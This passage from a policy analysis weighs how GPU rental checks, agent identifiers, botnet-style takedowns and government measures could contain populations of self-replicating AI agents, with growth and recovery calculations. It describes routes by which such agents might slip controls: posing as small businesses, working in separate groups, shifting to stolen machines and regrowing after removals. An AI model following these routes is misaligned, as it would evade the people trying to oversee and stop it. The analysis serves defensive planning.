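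Self-propagating agents would mostly fall outside this rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed adjusted for the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a data centre could rent around 760 of them to the listed companies before it needed a licence. At October's price of $2.74 an hour for each chip, renting that many would cost about $350,000 a week. The rule also has no general requirement to identify customers elsewhere, so it would not apply to an agent posing as a small business in Canada.

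Researchers who favour customer checks have also focused on large users. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that compute providers identify customers who rent enough to train the most advanced models. They argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can see how much compute a customer uses and withdraw access at any time. In 2024, Heim and other colleagues added that cloud companies could keep records, verify what customers were doing and enforce rules on behalf of governments.

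These are good arguments for watching large training runs, but they apply less well to a population of many small customers. A threshold low enough to catch a unit on one H100 would also catch students, researchers and small companies. The main reason to check small customers has to be accountability, since a verified account would give investigators a person to contact when an agent causes trouble.

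India already requires much more than the American rules do. In 2022, its computer emergency response team ordered cloud companies, data centres and virtual private network (VPN) providers to record customers' validated names, addresses and reasons for using the service, and to keep the records for at least five years after a customer leaves. Several VPN companies responded by removing their servers from India and serving Indian customers from abroad, so a national rule can move a service to another country without ending it.

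### Costs, privacy and gaps in coverage

Identity checks affect every customer, almost all of whom are honest. If cloud companies with a million honest customers wrongly turned away 1 per cent of them, 10,000 people would lose access. That is almost three times the roughly 3,500 rented units that $100 million a year could support in the earlier example.

The cost of checking a customer is a larger share of a smaller bill. If a check cost $5, it would be about 1 per cent of an H100's weekly rent, but nearly a third of a $16 weekly bill for a small model. Smaller providers would also find it harder to pay for staff to investigate doubtful cases.

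Identity checks raise serious privacy concerns because providers would have to store documents that thieves could use to impersonate customers. Some people, such as journalists working under hostile governments, may also have good reasons to use computing services anonymously. The photo identification requirement described in *Priceless* drove most customers away, but people buying medicine from an illegal pharmacy probably had stronger reasons than most people to stay anonymous.

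Customer checks would be harder to apply to small marketplaces for graphics processors (GPUs) than to large cloud companies. A marketplace may rent out machines that belong to many people in different countries, so a rule would have to specify whether the marketplace or each owner is responsible for checking customers. There seem to be no good public figures on how much compute can be rented without a customer check. Checks on GPU rental would also miss a persona that runs on a cheap web server and calls a model hosted elsewhere, so model providers would need their own checks.

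Even a perfect customer check at sign-up does not establish who uses the account afterwards. A person might willingly let an agent use their account, or a thief might take over an honest customer's account. Providers would still have to watch for suspicious use, and customer checks can make that easier by linking accounts that belong to the same person.

### Identifying AI agents

Another approach is to identify the agent as well as its owner. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving identifiers to individual instances of AI systems. Someone dealing with an agent could use its identifier to look up information such as safety certifications, and an investigator could find whom to contact about an incident. Payment companies have begun to build something similar for shopping. In 2025, Visa introduced a system that lets approved agents prove to online shops that they are not malicious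 bots.

Identifiers would be most useful for agents with a responsible owner. An unauthorised agent has no reason to carry one, so identifiers would restrict it only if businesses could tell agents from people and refused to deal with unidentified agents. Other researchers have therefore proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. These would reduce the privacy problem, but someone would have to issue them and decide what to do about people who lend theirs to an agent.

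Websites' existing checks already cause some of this friction, which is why people had to open accounts for the agents in the OpenLife experiment.

### Could governments keep agents away from GPUs?

In a 2024 forum discussion, AI safety researchers disagreed about how much payment systems and customer checks could limit agents' access to rented compute. One participant thought it would be hard to stop agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. A larger group of agents could do more work but would also be easier to detect and shut down.

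Another participant replied that untracked GPUs were already spread around the world and that many sellers asked few questions. Even if the United States and its allies introduced strict controls, some countries would probably keep looser ones. Agents could also work in many separate groups, so finding one would not expose the rest. The participant compared these groups to insurgents and hacker networks, which governments have struggled to eliminate even with large resources. Someone else reported renting 24 H100s the week before without any identity check.

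The two sides disagreed less than it first seemed. The participant who doubted that governments could completely shut agents out accepted that governments could keep them away from most GPUs, and expected the agents' position to worsen as controls on new processors improved. This participant did not claim that agents could obtain even 5 per cent of the world's GPUs, or compete with a well-funded company.

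Part of the discussion assumed that agents would need very large models. One participant estimated that a model with five terabytes of weights would need 8 to 12 servers, each with eight H100s. Renting these would cost about $29,000 to $44,000 a week at October 2026 prices, so a provider might have reason to check the customer. But the 27-billion-parameter model in Palisade's experiment needs only one GPU. Smaller models therefore support those who doubted that controls could keep agents out completely.

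Keeping agents out of most of the market could still make a population die out. If the remaining sellers are expensive or unreliable, the units that use them may not earn enough to replace those that are lost. But if units using those sellers each add more than one successor on average, the population could continue indefinitely, even if every large cloud company had excluded it.

### The effect on growth

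In the earlier model of rented compute, a population grows at a weekly rate of (r − c)/F − μ. Payment controls could lower a unit's income (r), while customer checks could raise its running cost (c), the cost of starting another unit (F), or the loss rate (μ). The table starts from the same example, with rent of $460 a week, a start-up cost of four weeks' rent, and weekly losses of 5 per cent. The three changes to it are invented, and the table assumes that new units start earning at once.

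| Effect of the checks | Weekly growth with one average-priced job a week | Weekly growth with two jobs a week | Units that $100 million a year supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4% | +39% | 3,480 |
| Agents pay 30% more for compute | −4% | +23% | 2,680 |
| Half of new units fail after spending their start-up money | −0.3% | +17% | 2,980 |
| Providers close more accounts, raising weekly losses to 15% | −6% | +29% | 2,610 |

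Any of these measures would stop a population that barely covers its costs, which agents in public experiments have not managed to do so far. None would stop agents that could reliably find two average-priced jobs a week. Their numbers would keep growing unless their rent rose to about 2.3 times its current level or their weekly losses rose to 44 per cent. A higher price would have little effect on agents that spend only a few dollars a week on a cheap model, so account closures would matter more for them.

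Checks would reduce the maximum population mainly by making each unit more expensive to sustain. A shortage of GPUs would matter only if agents could afford more GPUs than they could rent. Suppose that 500,000 H100s were available to rent and that checks kept agents away from 98 per cent of them. Agents with $100 million a year still could not afford to rent all of the remaining 10,000.

Higher costs for rented compute would also make stolen compute more attractive. In the earlier comparison, a rented unit cost $552 a week, including its share of replacing lost units. An agent that could keep a stolen machine for ten days would save money if access cost less than $789. If rent and start-up costs rose by 30 per cent, that limit would rise to about $1,030. Some agents might then stop renting compute and break into machines instead, which customer checks could not prevent.

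## How well do takedowns and clean-ups work?

The closest precedent for removing agents from stolen machines is the takedown, a coordinated action by police, companies or courts to disable a criminal network. Where researchers have measured a clear effect, takedowns and related police actions have cut criminal activity by 20 to 40 per cent for three to 13 weeks. Cleaning the infected machines is slower, and in the best-measured case it was still incomplete after six years.

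### Who takes part

Takedowns involve many organisations because none has all the necessary powers. Police and prosecutors can arrest suspects and seize servers, usually with a court's permission and only in their own country. Security companies and academics work out how a network communicates and count its machines. Domain registries, which manage internet names such as those ending in .com, can block the names a network uses or redirect them to a server that defenders control. Internet providers know which customer is behind an infected address, so often only they can contact the owner. Software makers can repair many machines at once with an update.

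Somebody also has to coordinate these organisations so they act at the same time, or the criminals will move whatever is left. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) describes how this worked in June 2026 for Operation Endgame, a series of international actions against malware. Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, brought the authorities together beforehand and set up a channel for legal follow-up. Europol passed information between police forces and compared their evidence on suspects, servers and money. National authorities then took down the servers.

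### Conficker's controller and its machines

Defenders can cut a botnet off from its controllers or clean the infected machines. With the Conficker worm, they were good at cutting off control but bad at cleaning the machines.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008. Each infected computer checked a new list of 250 domain names every day for instructions. Microsoft, domain registries, security companies, academics and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, formed the Conficker Working Group and tried to register or block every name before the worm's author could use it. The author responded with a version that used 50,000 names a day. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the working group had less than three weeks to arrange blocks in more than 100 countries, and that it largely succeeded.

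The group made a few mistakes, and nearly a million computers received the new version. Some of those computers later ran a program that sold fake anti-virus software. But almost all the members interviewed thought they had kept the author from controlling the botnet. They were judging their own work, though the author's decision to abandon the botnet supports their view.

The Conficker Working Group considered clean-up its biggest failure. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) studied records of infected machines trying to reach their controller between 2009 and 2014. Nearly a million machines still had the Conficker worm six years after it appeared, and the number fell by only 37 per cent a year in the median country. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than use of the old Windows versions that the worm infected.

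Asghari and colleagues found no sign that the Conficker worm declined faster in countries with national centres that helped internet providers warn customers and clean their computers. They could compare only about seven such countries with the rest, so they might have missed a small effect. Providers may also have ignored Conficker because its author could no longer use it. That would have been a mistake, because about 15 per cent of the machines in GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous botnet, seemed to have Conficker too. Two North American providers that warned their customers said that some ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

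Automatic updates probably mattered more. At the peak, countries where unlicensed software was common had 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable computer as countries where it was rare, after allowing for technological development. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn updates off. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend installing security updates by default and giving them to everyone, including people who have not paid for the software.

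A decline of 37 per cent a year is a loss of about 0.9 per cent a week, compared with 20 per cent in the first section's example. If owners removed AI agents that slowly, each unit would last more than two years on average, so even slow copying would make the population grow.

Cutting off the controller would also achieve less against AI agents than against a worm like Conficker. A Conficker machine without instructions could do little except keep spreading the worm, whereas an AI agent can make its own decisions, so arresting the person who started a population of agents might not affect the population at all.

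### Botnets that came back

In January 2021, police in eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that installed other criminals' malware. They used those servers to send the infected computers an update that removed Emotet in April. This dealt with both the servers and the infected machines, but Emotet returned in November, about ten months after the takeover, when the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on computers they already controlled. Even a thorough clean-up may not last if the operators are free and somebody can supply them with more machines.

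Operation Endgame has tried to avoid this by attacking many suppliers of access at once. Police arrested four people in May 2024 in what Eurojust called the largest operation ever against botnets (Fortune, 2024). Four more large rounds have followed.

| Round | Servers taken down | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 100 | Over 2,000 domains seized, four arrests |
| May 2025 | More than 300 | 20 arrest warrants, over €3 million in cryptocurrency seized |
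| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 domains seized, one main suspect arrested |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 domains disabled, 27 million sets of stolen data recovered |
| November 2026 | 235 | 218 domains seized, 681 infected websites cleaned |

The 2025 figures come from Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) and its follow-up that November. The latest server count comes from Zorz's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026), and the domain and website counts come from the Dutch police (Politie), in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026).

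These numbers measure how much the police seized, not how much crime they prevented. Targets showed clear signs of recovering between rounds. Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware* reports that the May 2025 round targeted new variants and successor groups that had appeared since the first round. DanaBot, one of the targets that May, had resurfaced by November, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that StealC, a password-stealing program, was a target in June 2026 and again less than five months later.

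A takedown is still useful if the criminals return, since they lose time and money, and the police can warn people whose passwords they recover. But it is hard to tell how much activity fell before they returned. Security Affairs' *Europol Disrupts StealC and Amadey Malware Infrastructure in Operation Endgame* notes that Microsoft linked StealC and a related program to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May 2026. The same count for July would be much better evidence of a drop than the number of servers.

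Evidence on home devices is even weaker. When authorities seized Kimwolf's infrastructure in March 2026, a new version was already running. In the same month, authorities from eight countries acted against a service that allegedly sold criminals access to malware victims' internet connections in 102 countries, according to Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026). Google and its partners dismantled the XCPE botnet only in November, so it is too early to know whether it will recover. There seem to be no good public figures on how many devices these actions cleaned. The most encouraging precedent is still Mirai, which lost most of its devices in roughly three months, probably largely because network operators intervened.

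### What happened to attack-for-hire services

The best measurements of takedowns come from studies of attack-for-hire services, or booters. Researchers can run decoy machines that the services try to use in their attacks, and count attacks before and after the police act. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) used this method for police actions up to 2018, and *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) followed a larger campaign that began in December 2022.

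| Action | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man linked to the vDOS service, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the Webstresser service, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences one of Mirai's authors, along with other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
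| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell below the expected level and then matched these periods to events. This method makes it easy to credit the police with a fall that had another cause, but differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser seizure, for example, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but more than doubled in the Netherlands, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

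In December 2022 the police seized the domains of 48 services, about half of those operating, and 25 came back, typically within a day. In May 2023 they seized 11, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back, typically within two days. The operators had learned to expect seizures. Those who registered a new domain typically took eight hours to get a site running on it in the first wave and two hours in the second.

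The sites that returned had lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors. But total attacks were back to normal by February, so customers had probably found other services. The two largest services, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both waves. Vu and colleagues note that attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may have caused only part of the drop in December 2022.

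Measures aimed at customers did comparatively well. Closing the forum's booter section, where services advertised, had the longest-lasting effect in the table. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent just a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning people in the UK that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped increasing while attacks on American ones kept rising, but the growth in attacks on British targets resumed after the adverts ended.

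Agents that sell work could lose customers if a takedown forced them to start again under new names. Agents that run entirely on stolen compute have no customers to lose and might recover faster.

### How long a population takes to recover

Suppose an operation removes a share f of a population that has a doubling time of T. If the survivors keep growing at the old rate, they return to the old size after

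T × log₂[1/(1 − f)]

Removing 90 per cent of the units leaves a tenth, and the population must then double 3.3 times to recover. If it doubles every three days, that takes ten days. The last column uses the slower-growing population from the first section.

| Share removed | Recovery if the population doubles every 3 days | Recovery if it doubles every 7 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 days | 7 weeks |
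| 90% | 10 days | 23 weeks |
| 99% | 20 days | 46 weeks |
| 99.9% | 30 days | 69 weeks |

Leaving a tenth as many units therefore delays the fast population's recovery by only another ten days. Reducing its growth rate can do more. If the operation removed 90 per cent of the units and also halved the growth rate, recovery would take 20 days. If defenders kept removing 21 per cent of the units every day, the population would not recover.

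The Endgame rounds were five to 12 months apart. Rounds that frequent might hold down the slow-growing population, but the fast-growing one would be at full size nearly all the time.

Recovery takes longer if the population had already filled most of the suitable machines. Starting from a tenth of its carrying capacity, the fast population would reach half of that capacity in about ten days but need 19 days to reach 90 per cent. Rival programs might take some of the emptied machines first. A population that depends on cooperation might not recover. In the earlier example with a threshold of 463 agents, a group of 1,000 could not grow back after losing 90 per cent of its agents, but a group of 10,000 could.

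A takedown can also give slower measures time to work. A manufacturer can send out an existing update within ten days, and surviving agents cannot return to machines that the update has secured against them.

### What defenders could cut off from AI agents

AI agents depend on more outside services than Conficker did, but which ones depends on where their model runs.

| What the agents use | Who could cut it off | What might survive |
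|---|---|---|
| Accounts with model providers | A few large companies | Agents that can use another company's model or an open-weight one |
| Websites that host open weights | The companies that run the sites | Every copy that somebody has already downloaded |
| Rented servers | Cloud companies and GPU marketplaces | Agents with hosts that do not cooperate, or on stolen machines |
| Hijacked home devices | Manufacturers, internet providers and owners | Agents on devices that no longer receive updates |

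Model providers are in the strongest position to stop these agents. An agent that calls a company's model cannot work without it, so the provider's role is much like that of a botnet's controller, but the provider is a lawful business and can act within minutes once it knows which accounts to close. Finding those accounts is harder, because a well-behaved agent looks like any other customer. If several providers are involved, they would also have to act together, as the domain registries did against Conficker.

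Removing open weights from a hosting website would stop new agents from downloading them there. It would not stop agents that already have a copy and can pass it on, and it would also cut off lawful users. People all over the world would have copies of a popular model before anyone knew there was a reason to remove it.

Once an agent has its own copy of the weights, no company can cut off its access to the model. Defenders can still disable the machine or cut off its internet connection or power. This is straightforward in a data centre whose owner cooperates. Doing it across a large number of household devices is harder, and the Conficker Working Group failed at that kind of task. Manufacturers could act much faster through automatic updates, but not on devices they no longer support, and XCPE's manufacturer allegedly ran the botnet itself.

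### Government options against a rogue AI

Governments might consider more drastic measures if a population of agents became dangerous enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three, limited to measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and imminently threatens people's survival or the US government.

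The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150. Nobody knows how much equipment this would destroy, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse considerably and data centres may be especially well shielded. The pulses would probably badly damage power grids, which people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

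The second is to shut down the internet. The United States has most influence over the domain name system, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But many other computers keep copies of the central records, and a capable AI might not need names to find other machines. Stopping traffic between the largest networks would require control of many foreign companies. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and Vermeer considers it impossible to do this completely in time to be useful.

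Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Agents with their own weights would still be running when the connection came back, so a week's shutdown would delay their growth by about a week unless people removed them in the meantime. People would have to organise that work without the internet, and the shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services.

The third option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs or to find and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two, partly because a government could give its programs whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could get. But nobody has built such a tool, and restrictions that kept it under control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. Even Welchia, a far simpler program, caused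 serious disruption while removing another worm.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. This is convincing for the extreme case, but it is weak evidence about smaller populations, because the study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network. Those measures would be the obvious way to deal with a few thousand agents, and they would do far less harm.

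### Reporting incidents and planning together

Local measures work only if somebody reports the problem early. In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and companies had no shared definition of a loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection relied mainly on AI developers' own tests and monitoring. The researchers warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains substantial resources before anyone notices. They recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents and to protect employees who do so.

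Some rules now set deadlines for reporting incidents. A California law signed in September 2025 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In 15 days, a population that doubles every three days would grow 32-fold. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a population that used other people's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, gives companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights. The same population would roughly triple in that time.

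Both sets of rules apply to AI developers, but if a criminal started a population from an open-weight model, the developer might not know. A cloud company, an internet provider or a victim would probably notice first. Reports from all of them would have to reach someone able to see that they were connected.

In 2009, the people fighting Conficker had to alert the US government through personal contacts. The Rendon Group recommends an official warning procedure, better information sharing between governments and companies, two or three paid staff to coordinate the volunteers, and working with internet providers on clean-up from the start. Operation Endgame already has some of this through Europol and Eurojust, which have permanent staff and established contacts with prosecutors and police. An agreement letting them bring in model providers and cloud companies at short notice would be a more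 practical first step than a new international body.

Governments would also need to agree on what they were dealing with. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack, and one of their key needs was to establish who was responsible. They learned only in the second round, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. A population that doubled every three days would have grown fivefold in that time.
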